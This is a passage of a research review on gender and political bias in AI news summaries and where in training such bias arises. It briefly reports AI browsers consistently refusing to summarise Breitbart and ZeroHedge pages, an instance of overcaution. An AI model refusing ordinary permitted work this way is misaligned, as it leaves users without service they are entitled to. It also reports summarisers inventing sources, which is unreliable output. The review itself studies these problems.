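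The people models invent are still mostly of one sex, presumably men. Claude's score of 0.500 means only that everyone it invented, perhaps just one person, was of the same sex as far as the program could tell, so it doesn't support Mekky and colleagues' conclusion that Claude struggles with hallucination. GPT-4.1-mini's 0.450 is more informative. If it is a simple proportion, it requires at least 20 invented people, 19 of them of one sex, which would almost never happen by chance.

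As in the life-story study, a model's size did not reliably predict its scores. Among the Llama models, the 3B version had the lowest score on all three measures, and the 8B version did worse than the 1B on two and no better on the third.

The makers of the commercial models in the table have since released newer ones. The evidence about needs and traits comes from an even narrower range of models, because Rickman and Subbiah et al. worked with confidential records and could use only models that ran on their own secure machines. A council that buys a summarising tool built on a large commercial model can't tell from these studies whether the tool will behave like Gemma or like Llama 3. The council could find out by swapping the sexes in a sample of its own notes, using code that Rickman has published.

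## Do models favour a political side when they summarise the news?

Researchers have variously reported that AI summaries lean left, lean right, underrepresent centrist views or shift towards the centre. Much of this disagreement seems to come from differences in how they measured slant, and nobody has shown a large, consistent preference for one side in ordinary summaries. The clearest sign of a one-sided effect is in a single product, the summariser in Microsoft's Edge browser, which tones down right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones.

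### Swapping presidents

The earliest large test, by Zhou and Tan, used models from around 2020. They ran their name swaps on PreSumm, an extractive model, and on BART, Pegasus and ProphetNet, three abstractive models trained to summarise on CNN/DailyMail. In the articles about Trump, replacing his name with Biden's, Obama's or Bush's made all three abstractive models use the politician's name more often. In the articles about Biden, replacing his name with Trump's made BART and Pegasus use the name less often.

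BART and ProphetNet named Bush, another Republican, more often than Biden in the same articles, which counts against reading the Trump result as hostility to Republicans. Zhou and Tan say they do not endorse an "anti-Trump/anti-conservative" reading of their results. Summary length could also explain the difference. The abstractive summaries tended to be slightly longer when the article was about Trump, and the count is relative to length, so the same number of mentions gave Trump a lower score. Pronouns could also explain it, since a model that wrote "Trump" once and "he" afterwards would score lower than one that kept repeating the name.

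Most of the models linked Biden to the title "Vice President", even in summaries of articles from 2021, when he was president. The articles in CNN/DailyMail end in April 2015, when Biden was vice president, so the models were probably repeating old facts rather than playing down his authority. The abstractive models also used the word "administration" more when Biden's name replaced Trump's. Old facts explain this difference less well, because neither man had led an administration by 2015. Zhou and Tan suggest that the models represent Trump more as an individual and less as the head of a government.

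Summaries changed most when the politician was at the centre of the story. Summaries of articles about impeachment changed a lot when Biden replaced Trump in the text, while those of articles about the coronavirus or the police changed little. The models also invented sources, as they did in Steen and Markert's tests. In its summary of a Columbus Dispatch article about young immigrants, Pegasus attributed opinions on the subject to Ruben Navarrette, a journalist the article never mentioned.

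### Default and partisan summaries

In *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) looked for political bias in whole summaries. They collected 20,344 articles through Google News, mostly from 2022 and 2023, on abortion, guns, health care, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Google's PaLM 2) summarised each article once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic perspective and once from a pro-Republican one.

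The researchers then trained one classifier to tell the default summaries from the pro-Democratic ones, and another to tell them from the pro-Republican ones. Their Polarization Index is the difference between the two accuracies:

index = accuracy(pro-Democratic or default?) − accuracy(pro-Republican or default?)

A negative index means the default summaries are harder to distinguish from the pro-Democratic ones, and so presumably more like them. The index was negative in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and topic and averaged −2.8 percentage points. LLaMA had the strongest lean on average (−4.9) and Vicuna had almost none. On guns, PaLM 2 scored −9.5 and Vicuna +1.3.

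These signals are weak. When Vijay and colleagues tested classifiers on summaries from the same model they were trained on, the classifiers distinguished default summaries from pro-Democratic ones with an average accuracy of 55%, and from pro-Republican ones with 58%. Guessing would have given 50%. The classifiers may also have picked up on length, since LLaMA's default summaries averaged 155 words, its pro-Democratic ones 164 and its pro-Republican ones 169.

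A bigger problem is that the index doesn't account for the article's own slant. If an article already favours stricter gun laws, a pro-Democratic summary needs few changes and a pro-Republican one needs many, so a perfectly faithful default summary gets a negative score. Braghieri and colleagues found that political articles from popular American outlets are slightly left of centre on average, which might be enough to produce an index of this size. Vijay and colleagues would need to score the slant of the articles to find out.

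They also conclude that different models share a political vocabulary, because the words most typical of pro-Democratic summaries overlapped by 55% on average. That average includes each model's perfect overlap with itself. The overlap between different models was about 41%, and some of that is unavoidable because every model summarised the same articles about guns and abortion.

### Newer models, conflicting results

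Four more recent papers disagree, most sharply about how summaries treat the centre. When Huang and colleagues gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, the summaries contained too much partisan material and too little from the centre. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite, a "center-collapse" in which summaries drift towards centrist wording. Xia and colleagues found that AI browsers make political news more neutral. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) reports that summaries of centrist reports mostly resembled left- and right-wing coverage about equally.

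| | Models | Texts summarised | Instruction | Judge of slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters | 742 articles on 181 events, 3 to 9 at a time | Combine the articles in a comprehensive summary | A BERT classifier trained on articles labelled by AllSides |
| Kennedy and colleagues | 9 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | 1,000 single articles | Be faithful, centrist, left or right | Gemini 3 Pro |
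| Xia and colleagues | Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet | 13,777 single articles | The browser's own summary function | GPT-5.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A Qwen, a DeepSeek, a Gemini and a GPT model | 1,018 reports from centrist outlets | Be neutral | Similarity to left and right outlets' reports on the same event |

In Huang and colleagues' test with balanced articles, a fair share for the left, right and centre would be 33% each. Averaged over the 13 models, the classifier rated 51.7% of the content as right-leaning, 37.5% as left-leaning and 10.8% as centrist. The centrist share was below 23% for every model. Right-leaning content had the largest share for ten models (up to 66%, for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma), and left-leaning content had the largest share for the other three (up to 54%, for the smallest Qwen).

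Opposite tilts in individual summaries can cancel out in the average. The smallest Gemma's overall shares look fairly even, at 41% left, 21% centre and 38% right. But across all 181 events, the gap between the largest and smallest shares within a single summary averaged 54 percentage points. Some of that gap is due to chance, since labelling ten sentences at random would produce an average gap of about 31 points.

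Huang and colleagues also conclude that medium-sized models are the fairest, but that conclusion depends on how one combines their measures. Among the Gemma models, the 12-billion-parameter version had the smallest gap between the three sides, but its summaries differed most from the articles in their mix of political leanings.

Zhang and colleagues found only tiny differences between models. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar each summary was to a left-wing and a right-wing report on the same event. Gemini's summaries were further to the right than GPT's by 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1. Judging by the reported effect size (0.14 standard deviations), Gemini's summary would be the more right-leaning of the two for about 56% of events, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. They found no significant difference among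 the other three models.

All four models summarised the same reports, so their results can be compared with one another. The results don't show whether any of the models is neutral, because Zhang and colleagues do not say how similar the original centrist reports were to each side's coverage.

### The judges disagree about the centre

Llama 3.1 8B appears in two of these papers, so their judges can be compared. Given Huang and colleagues' plain instruction, the model wrote summaries that the BERT classifier rated as 54% right-leaning and only 7% centrist. When Kennedy and colleagues explicitly asked it for right-leaning summaries, Gemini 3 Pro labelled just 7% of them as right-leaning and most of the others as centrist. Llama is unlikely to lean right less often when asked to do so. The summaries also differed in length and number of source articles, but the most likely explanation is that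 the two judges have very different standards for what counts as centrist.

Each judge has a weakness that could explain its result. The BERT classifier may recognise news outlets rather than political leaning, as Baly and colleagues' first classifier did when trained on the same collection. AI-written summaries come from no outlet, so the classifier's labels for them may mean little. It also counts a text as centrist if it resembles the articles AllSides labelled Center, and such a text may still be slanted.

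Gemini 3 Pro errs towards the centre. Kennedy and colleagues first had all nine models label 12,000 complete articles, a third each from the left, centre and right, and the commercial models labelled far too many as centrist. Gemini's chance-corrected agreement with AllSides was 0.205. Given the equal split, that corresponds to matching the AllSides label for about 47% of articles (1/3 + 0.205 × 2/3).

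That figure is a baseline for the summaries. When Kennedy and colleagues asked models for faithful summaries, Gemini's labels for the summaries matched those of the original articles 38% to 44% of the time, depending on which model wrote them. Labelling everything centrist would score 33%. So most of the apparent collapse was already present when Gemini labelled whole articles. Summarising may have removed some further slant, but the samples were different, so the remaining drop of three to nine points is uncertain. To measure it properly, the study should also have had Gemini label the 1,000 original articles.

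A separate test by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. When they asked their four models to label news articles by political leaning, the Gemini model was the most likely to label both left- and right-leaning articles as centrist.

In the browser study, GPT-5.2 rated the original articles as well as the summaries, one text at a time, so the researchers could compare each summary's rating with its article's. This is a much better design, but they instructed GPT-5.2 to rate the author's framing and ignore views that the text merely quotes, paraphrases or describes. Summaries consist largely of such descriptions. If a columnist writes that the port strike is blackmail, the summary might say that "the article argues that the strike is blackmail". GPT-5.2 could then treat the opinion as merely described and rate the summary as neutral, even though it contains only the employers' side.

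GPT-5.2's ratings of ideological bias matched a human annotator's for 80% of 100 articles and summaries. Two human annotators agreed with each other about as often, so GPT-5.2 was not obviously worse than a person. But people following the same definition of bias would also miss whatever that definition leaves out.

A direct test would be to have BERT, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and human readers from both parties score the same set of summaries and the original articles. Until someone does this, the summaries that Huang and colleagues labelled partisan could easily be the same kind of text as those that Kennedy and colleagues labelled centrist.

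### One article or several

Combining articles might make a summary more partisan. Suppose three newspapers cover a port strike. All three report the dates and the closed docks, but only the left-wing paper discusses a pay cut and only the right-wing one discusses the cost to small firms. A summary that states the shared facts once and then adds each side's distinctive points could contain little that looks centrist. It would still be balanced between left and right, and readers might find it more useful than one that repeats the shared facts three times.

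Huang and colleagues did not test this, because their models never summarised the articles one at a time. Their results also rest on a fairly small sample. Every event had to include articles from all three political leanings, so the 75 events with exactly three articles were balanced, with one from each. Few of the larger events can have been balanced.

They tested whether the order of the articles mattered by putting a left, centre or right article first. None of their 195 comparisons with a random order was statistically significant. That is reassuring, but even if order had no effect, about ten should have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. Many of the comparisons overlap, which could explain why none did, or the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a modest effect.

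### What the model was asked to write

The studies' instructions to the models differ enough to explain some of the conflict between their results. Zhang and colleagues asked for neutral summaries and mostly got them, so we can infer little from their results about how models summarise without that instruction. Kennedy and colleagues included examples of left, centre and right framing in their prompts, even when they wanted a faithful summary. These examples may have made the models more careful about politics than usual.

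Their other prompts show how far an instruction can shift a summary's political leaning. The table gives the share of summaries that Gemini 3 Pro labelled as having the requested leaning.

| Model | Asked for left | Asked for centre | Asked for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 72.4% | 93.5% | 17.0% |
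| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 91.3% | 7.0% |
| Phi 4 mini | 17.4% | 90.8% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 89.4% | 6.8% |

All nine models succeeded more often with left-leaning summaries than with right-leaning ones. Either they are worse at writing from the right, or Gemini has a higher threshold for labelling a text right-wing. Zhang and colleagues' results count somewhat against the second explanation, since their Gemini model recognised right-leaning articles better than left-leaning ones. But Vijay and colleagues found that pro-Republican summaries stood out more from the default than pro-Democratic ones did, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. Their study used older models, and its classifiers could have been picking up differences other than ideology.

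The high scores for centrist summaries may partly result from Gemini's tendency to label texts centrist. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training causes the drift to the centre, and that Grok 4 is an exception because its developer, xAI, tries to avoid needless refusals. This explanation is a guess, because they did not compare versions of a model with and without that training.

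### What AI browsers do to partisan news

Xia and colleagues' study is the best guide to the summaries people read because it tested finished products. In February and March 2026, they used a program to open political articles from 2024 and the first half of 2025 in three browsers and request a summary from each browser's assistant. On average, the summary was less ideologically biased than the article for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. Neutral articles received neutral summaries 95% of the time.

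These percentages make the effect look more uniform than it was. The overall shares of left, neutral and right texts differed greatly between browsers.

| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning | Left-leaning texts per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 21.2% | 60.8% | 18.0% | 1.18 |
| Comet's summaries | 19.4% | 62.7% | 17.9% | 1.08 |
| Chrome's summaries | 16.7% | 67.9% | 15.5% | 1.08 |
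| Edge's summaries | 15.8% | 74.8% | 9.4% | 1.69 |

Comet made many partisan articles neutral but also made some neutral ones partisan, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. An imperfect judge could produce such changes by rating similar texts differently. Chrome reduced slant on both sides about equally. Edge had the largest effect, reducing slant in 53% of right-leaning articles compared with 34% of left-leaning ones.

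The researchers also rated each text's attitude to the two main American parties. Summaries were least likely to tone down criticism of Republicans. Of the articles hostile to Republicans, 23% received more neutral summaries, compared with 41% of those favourable to them. For Democrats, the figures were 33% for hostile articles and 35% for favourable ones.

Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles with their summaries and concluded that the content of the articles explains at least part of this. Articles that attacked Republicans tended to be about nothing else, so the summary had to include the criticism. Attacks on Democrats were more often a side theme in articles praising Republicans, so a summary could leave them out. The labels fit this account, since 27% of the articles hostile to Democrats also favoured Republicans, while 14% of those hostile to Republicans also favoured Democrats.

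All three browsers summarised the same articles, so the articles can't be why Edge differs from the other two. Edge usually introduces its text as a "clear, concise summary", but sometimes replaces "concise" with "neutral". It did so for 6.6% of the articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. This is too rare to account for the gap by itself, but it suggests that something in Edge handles pro-Republican articles differently. Outsiders can't see Microsoft's instructions to the model, and the company may have changed them since March.

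The direction of the lean also varied by topic. Among neutral articles about gender and diversity, 14% received left-leaning summaries and 3% right-leaning ones. For immigration, the figures were 10% and 2%. On guns, left-leaning articles lost their slant more often than right-leaning ones (36% against 28%), although Vijay and colleagues had found the strongest pro-Democratic lean on that topic. Only 162 articles were about guns, so the difference could be due to chance. Even so, a single left-right score for a model would hide much of the variation between topics.

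The outlet's leaning also seemed to affect the summaries. When neutral articles came from right-leaning outlets, 9% of the summaries leaned right and 1% leaned left. When they came from left-leaning outlets, 6% leaned left and almost none leaned right. The outlet's name may have influenced the browsers, or the articles may have had a faint slant that the summaries made more obvious.

About 83% of the sentences in the summaries were fully supported by the article, with no significant difference between left, centre and right outlets. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the most common errors involved attribution. For example, if one politician says a strike is illegal and another says it is harmful, a summary may attribute both claims to both politicians. Such errors can misstate someone's position without making the text look slanted.

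Xia and colleagues left out two outlets they had planned to include, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently refused to summarise their pages. Breitbart is well to the right, so its readers may have noticed the missing summaries more than any change of tone. The reason for the refusals is unclear, though Comet's message attributed them to the user's or their organisation's settings.

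The browser summaries were also calmer than the articles. Xia and colleagues rated 49% of the articles as negative, but only 35% to 38% of the summaries, and anger faded in the summaries of more than half of the articles that expressed it. Huang and colleagues, however, found that summaries were slightly less neutral in tone than the articles. They measured sentiment towards people and organisations sentence by sentence, while Xia and colleagues judged each text as a whole. A summary that dropped a columnist's angry language but kept all the accusations could therefore look calmer on Xia and colleagues' measure without looking more neutral on Huang and colleagues'.

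### Do slanted summaries change readers' views?

There is good evidence that AI-written text can change political opinions, but much less about ordinary news summaries. The closest experiment is in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). Its 2,004 participants looked at mock search results on four publicly debated topics, some with an AI summary that took a particular stance and some with no summary. Those who saw a summary moved towards its stance in their attitudes, policy support and intended behaviour. Their attitudes moved more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle, but its position made no such difference to policy support or intended behaviour.

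The summaries in that experiment were deliberately slanted, whereas most slants measured in real news summaries are small. The comparison group also saw no summary, so part of the effect may come from reading any extra argument. A summary that faithfully reports a one-sided article might influence readers as much as one that adds its own slant.

Telling readers that a text was written by AI probably does little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly between messages attributed to an AI model, those attributed to a human expert and those with no label. The experiment did not test summaries of someone else's reporting, and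 readers may trust those even more than policy messages.

In *When AI Rewrites the News* (2026), Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues tested rewritten news with about 180 Americans and a control group of 45. They used a language model to rewrite real articles with neutral or extreme sentiment and balanced or one-sided framing. Disclosing the model's role slightly increased readers' trust, so labelling a slanted summary as AI-written could make it more convincing.

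None of these experiments compares readers of a partisan article with readers of an ordinary AI summary of it. UCLA's *language models and public perceptions of antisemitism and islamophobia* project comes closer, because it analyses AI summaries of news about Israel and Palestine and surveys people on how those summaries affect their perceptions. Xia and colleagues also call for experiments that compare summaries with the original articles. Their own collection would supply the material. One group could read a pro-Republican article, another Edge's summary of it and a third Comet's summary, and all three could answer the same questions about the issue and the people on each side.

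## At which stage of training does the bias enter?

Bias can enter at every stage of training, but the stages seem to have different effects. A model gets most of its associations between people and subjects from pretraining. Fine-tuning strongly affects how often those associations lead to errors, and the later training of chat models can change their political answers and how often they write about women. Only some of the evidence comes from experiments that change one stage and hold the others fixed, and very little of it concerns news summaries.

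OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) describes the Reddit summariser that Stiennon and colleagues built. It names four sources of bias: the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data, the human feedback and the researchers themselves. OpenAI had not measured how large these biases were, and advised against using the model with the public unless someone first studied the biases relevant to that use.

To show that one stage causes a bias, researchers have to change that stage, keep the others fixed and compare the finished models. Pretraining a large model twice is expensive, so they often measure only the correlation between what a model learned before fine-tuning and the mistakes it makes afterwards.

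### From a name to a false nationality

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) traced a nationality bias from pretraining into summaries. There seems to be no equally detailed study of gender or political bias.

Researchers collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, each of which gives the person's nationality, and replaced the person's name with one from another country, leaving the rest unchanged. One paragraph described the sprinter Antoine Richard, and all it said about his origins was that he was from France. When they changed his name to Naoki Tsukahara, BART fine-tuned on XSum wrote that the athlete "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

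A summary counted as an error if it gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text. The table shows how often this happened, and how often each model, before fine-tuning, correctly completed a sentence stating a named person's country of citizenship.

| | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-XSum, summaries with the error | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% |
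| Pegasus-XSum, summaries with the error | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| BART before fine-tuning, correct guesses | 14.3% | 54.5% | 71.2% | 35.3% |
| Pegasus before fine-tuning, correct guesses | 12.3% | 18.5% | 44.0% | 15.7% |

The American names came from the United States, Cuba and Brazil. The averages appear to include cases that can't produce an error because the name and the biography came from the same country. Without those cases, BART's error rate for Asian names would be about 29%.

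Only the name changed, so the name caused these errors. BART could have been recognising famous people, so Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. The error rate was 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese names, but only 4% for German names and 2% for French names, down from about 18% for French names in the main test. Recognition may therefore explain much of the error rate for European names, but it doesn't explain the rate for Asian names.

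The error rate depended on the biography as well as the name. European names led to errors in 21% of summaries when the biography was of someone from Asia or Africa, but in 6% when it was of an American or another European.

### What pretraining and fine-tuning each contributed

The countries whose names a model recognised best before fine-tuning were also the ones it wrongly inserted into its summaries most often. Ladhak and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order. The correlation was 0.80 for BART and 0.81 for Pegasus after fine-tuning on XSum. When they fine-tuned BART on CNN/DailyMail or New York Times articles instead, it made fewer errors, but the correlations were higher, at 0.91 and 0.94 respectively.

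Three datasets with different styles produced nearly the same ranking, so XSum alone can't be the source of the associations. But this evidence is correlational and covers only fifteen countries. Japanese names appear near the word "Japan" in almost any collection of text, so a model could learn the link in pretraining, in fine-tuning or in both. A direct test would weaken the link during pretraining and then repeat the same fine-tuning.

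The evidence about fine-tuning is closer to causal because it comes from comparing three versions of BART with the same pretraining and dataset, XSum. Fine-tuning changed all the parameters in the first version, only small added layers called adapters in the second, and only the last layer in the third.

| Part of BART trained on XSum | All names | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
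| All parameters | 12.9% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% | 36.4 |
| Adapters | 6.7% | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% | 35.1 |
| Last layer | 4.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 32.6 |

Adapters roughly halved the errors and only slightly lowered ROUGE, the measure of overlap with the reference summaries. Training only the last layer cut the errors further, but that version copied much longer passages from the text, so it had fewer chances to add anything that wasn't there. The adapter version came from another team, so other details of its training may have differed.

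Ladhak and colleagues conclude that lighter fine-tuning reduces the number of errors but doesn't change how they are distributed. The order stayed roughly the same, with Asian names always producing the most errors and European names the second most, but the proportions changed. Asian names produced twice as many errors as European ones after full fine-tuning, and nearly four times as many when only the last layer was fine-tuned.

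### Does this apply to gender and politics?

The people that models invent seem to follow a similar pattern. In Steen and Markert's tests, BART invented far more people after fine-tuning on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, but the male share was almost the same. The fine-tuning data may therefore affect how often a model invents someone, while pretraining may make that person more likely to be a man. But both datasets contain more men than women, so fine-tuning could also have produced the male majority. The fine-tuning data probably supplied some of the invented people, such as the CNN and BBC contributors whom the models wrongly credited.

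The nationality result is much weaker evidence about omissions. BART used a learned association to add a detail the text didn't support. Leaving the mediator out of a summary of the port strike because she is a woman would be a different kind of error, and adapters might have no effect on it. Ladhak and colleagues tested neither gender nor politics and don't claim that their result applies to other biases.

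### When stereotypes form

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined stereotypes more generally, in more than 780 versions of models saved at different points in training. It used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or phrase, one matching a stereotype and the other contradicting it. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so 50% is neutral.

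In a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little after that. The model preferred the stereotyped wording most strongly where the same words often occurred together in its pretraining data. This correlation is consistent with the model learning stereotypes along with the rest of the language, but does not prove it.

Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data, which is a better test of whether the data causes the bias. Removing Reddit from one collection brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both of their benchmarks. For race, it raised the score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other.

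They apparently used one model for each mixture of data, so some of these changes could be due to chance. In a separate test, they compared ten models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The overall score on one benchmark varied by about 4 percentage points, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. To be confident about the effect of Reddit, they would need several models trained with Reddit data and several trained without it.

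### Adding partisan text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of political text by continuing to pretrain separate copies of two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size. Three contained news from outlets that AllSides rated left, centre or right. The other three contained posts from left-leaning, right-leaning or non-political Reddit forums. Before training, a classifier removed text that looked hateful.

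The researchers then gave each copy the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a quiz that scores social and economic views from −10 to 10. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and another model classified whether the response agreed with it.

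The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal), but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. Longer training on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

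Feng and colleagues also checked whether the added text affected later tasks. They fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and its four partisan copies to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same examples for each. Overall accuracy on hate speech barely differed between the models. Accuracy on misinformation was 88.8% for the original, 88.6% for the copy trained on left-leaning news and 86.0% for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts.

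The copies differed more in whom they protected. The table gives their scores for detecting hate speech against five groups.

| Added text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Women | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
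| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

The left-leaning copies were better at detecting hate against Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and the right-leaning copies were slightly better at detecting hate against white people. Feng and colleagues say that right-leaning models also tended to do better for men, but the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts had the worst score for men. Most of the gaps are one or two points, and the breakdown has no uncertainty ranges. When detecting misinformation, left-leaning copies were stricter about right-leaning outlets and more lenient towards outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, while right-leaning copies did the reverse.

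Because the copies started from the same model and had the same fine-tuning, this is causal evidence that partisan text can change a model's later decisions, even after a filter has removed hateful material. But the models were trained on this text in concentrated form just before fine-tuning, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes it with other text. Classifying posts as hateful or harmless is also very different from summarising, so a summariser with the same partisan pretraining might not treat the two sides of a news story differently.

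### Fine-tuning on tweets

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, measured political balance in summaries before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned nine versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2 to summarise groups of tweets about Covid-19 and elections, then gave each version sets of 20 political tweets. A quarter, half or three quarters of the tweets in a set leaned left, and the rest leaned right.

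A classifier labelled each sentence of the summary as left or right. The score compares the balance of the tweets with the balance of the summary, where L and R are the left and right shares:

score = ½ [(L_tweets − R_tweets) − (L_summary − R_summary)]

The two shares always add up to 1, so the score is the left share of the tweets minus the left share of the summary. A negative score means the summary leans further left than the tweets. If half the tweets lean left and the score is −0.26, then 76% of the summary leans left.

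Converting the scores for the smaller version of BART into percentages makes the effect of fine-tuning easier to see. Prefix-tuning, in the last row, keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains only extra values that the model reads alongside the text.

| Left-leaning share of BART's summaries | 75% of tweets left-leaning | 50% left-leaning | 25% left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63% | 53% | 48% |
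| All parameters | 86% | 76% | 71% |
| Adapters | 76% | 55% | 36% |
| Last layer | 73% | 55% | 49% |
| Prefix-tuning | 58% | 45% | 36% |

After full fine-tuning, BART's summaries were mostly left-leaning even when three quarters of the tweets leaned right. Across the nine models, summaries of evenly mixed tweets were on average 5 percentage points from an even split before fine-tuning, 21 points after full fine-tuning and 13 points with adapters. Adapters did better than full fine-tuning for eight of the nine models, though only barely for the largest T5, and did much worse for the smallest T5.

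Huang, Fayek and Zhang also fine-tuned the models on one topic at a time, and the advantage of adapters disappeared. With Covid-19 tweets alone, both methods were about 16 points from an even split. With election tweets alone, full fine-tuning was 13 points away and adapters were 17. The researchers conclude that adapters need varied training topics. But using one topic also meant using fewer tweets, which could explain the result instead.

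They suggest that a model's bias after fine-tuning mainly reflects its bias before fine-tuning. The scores for evenly mixed tweets don't support this very well. Of the nine models, the medium-sized T5 had the strongest lean before fine-tuning and almost the weakest after full fine-tuning. The larger BART started close to even and ended with the strongest lean.

The design provides good evidence that the fine-tuning method changed the models' output, but weaker evidence that the change was political. The classifier was trained on tweets, and fine-tuning makes the output read less like tweets. If the classifier tends to label bland summary sentences as left-leaning, every model will appear to move left. Running it on human-written summaries of tweets split evenly between left and right would show how much of the shift is real.

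### The labellers and the researchers

Human feedback can change a summariser quickly, and not always as its developers intended. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt in which researchers asked labellers only to ensure that summaries were accurate. The labellers preferred sentences copied straight from the text, so the models learned to copy.

Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular comments on their work. They defined the goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". This brought the labellers' judgments closer to the researchers' own, which is why the model card lists the researchers as a separate source of bias. OpenAI also says in the card that human feedback can teach a model a chosen behaviour but is not a way to decide what that behaviour should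 be.

Neither project tested whether different labellers would have produced summaries with a different balance of women and men, or of the political left and right. To test this fairly, researchers would give two groups of labellers the same posts and instructions, train a model on each group's choices, and run the name-swap test on both models.

The effects of feedback can also spread to other kinds of text. Stiennon and colleagues collected preferences only on Reddit posts, yet their model also wrote good summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. If labellers tended to overlook one person's side in posts about relationships, the model's news summaries might show the same bias.

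### How chat models differ from base models

Chat models start as base models, which have had only pretraining. Comparing a chat model with its base model shows the combined effect of the later training stages, but not which stage caused a given change.

For gender, the later stages seem to make models write about women more often without removing stereotypes. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied 220 occupations in Dolma, the open dataset used to pretrain the first OLMo model. Only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model wrote about women even less often than its data did. Two further-trained versions wrote about them much more often, but still less often in traditionally male jobs.

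The example answers used for this further training were 61% male, which is more balanced than Dolma. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this balance raised the share of women, but they did not test this by retraining a model on different examples. They also prompted the base model with unfinished sentences and the other models with questions, which could explain part of the change.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found a similar shift in OLMo 3. Each version of the model wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't state the person's sex. Compared with the base model, the odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers and 3.14 times after a final round of reinforcement learning. The uncertainty ranges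 for these three figures overlap heavily, so only the first increase is clear. Carpenters and mechanics in the stories remained overwhelmingly male.

Counting words in the training data would not have predicted this. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the example answers, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were of men. The same could be true of summarisation datasets, so we can't predict how male-dominated a model's summaries will be from the male majority in XSum's articles alone.

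In several comparisons, most of the political lean appeared after pretraining. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three base models with their chat versions on questions from an American election survey. The base models' answers were near the centre, while the chat versions' answers were close to those of strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also reports that base models were roughly neutral and shifted left after further training. The data may contribute to this shift, since Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset they examined, including those used after pretraining.

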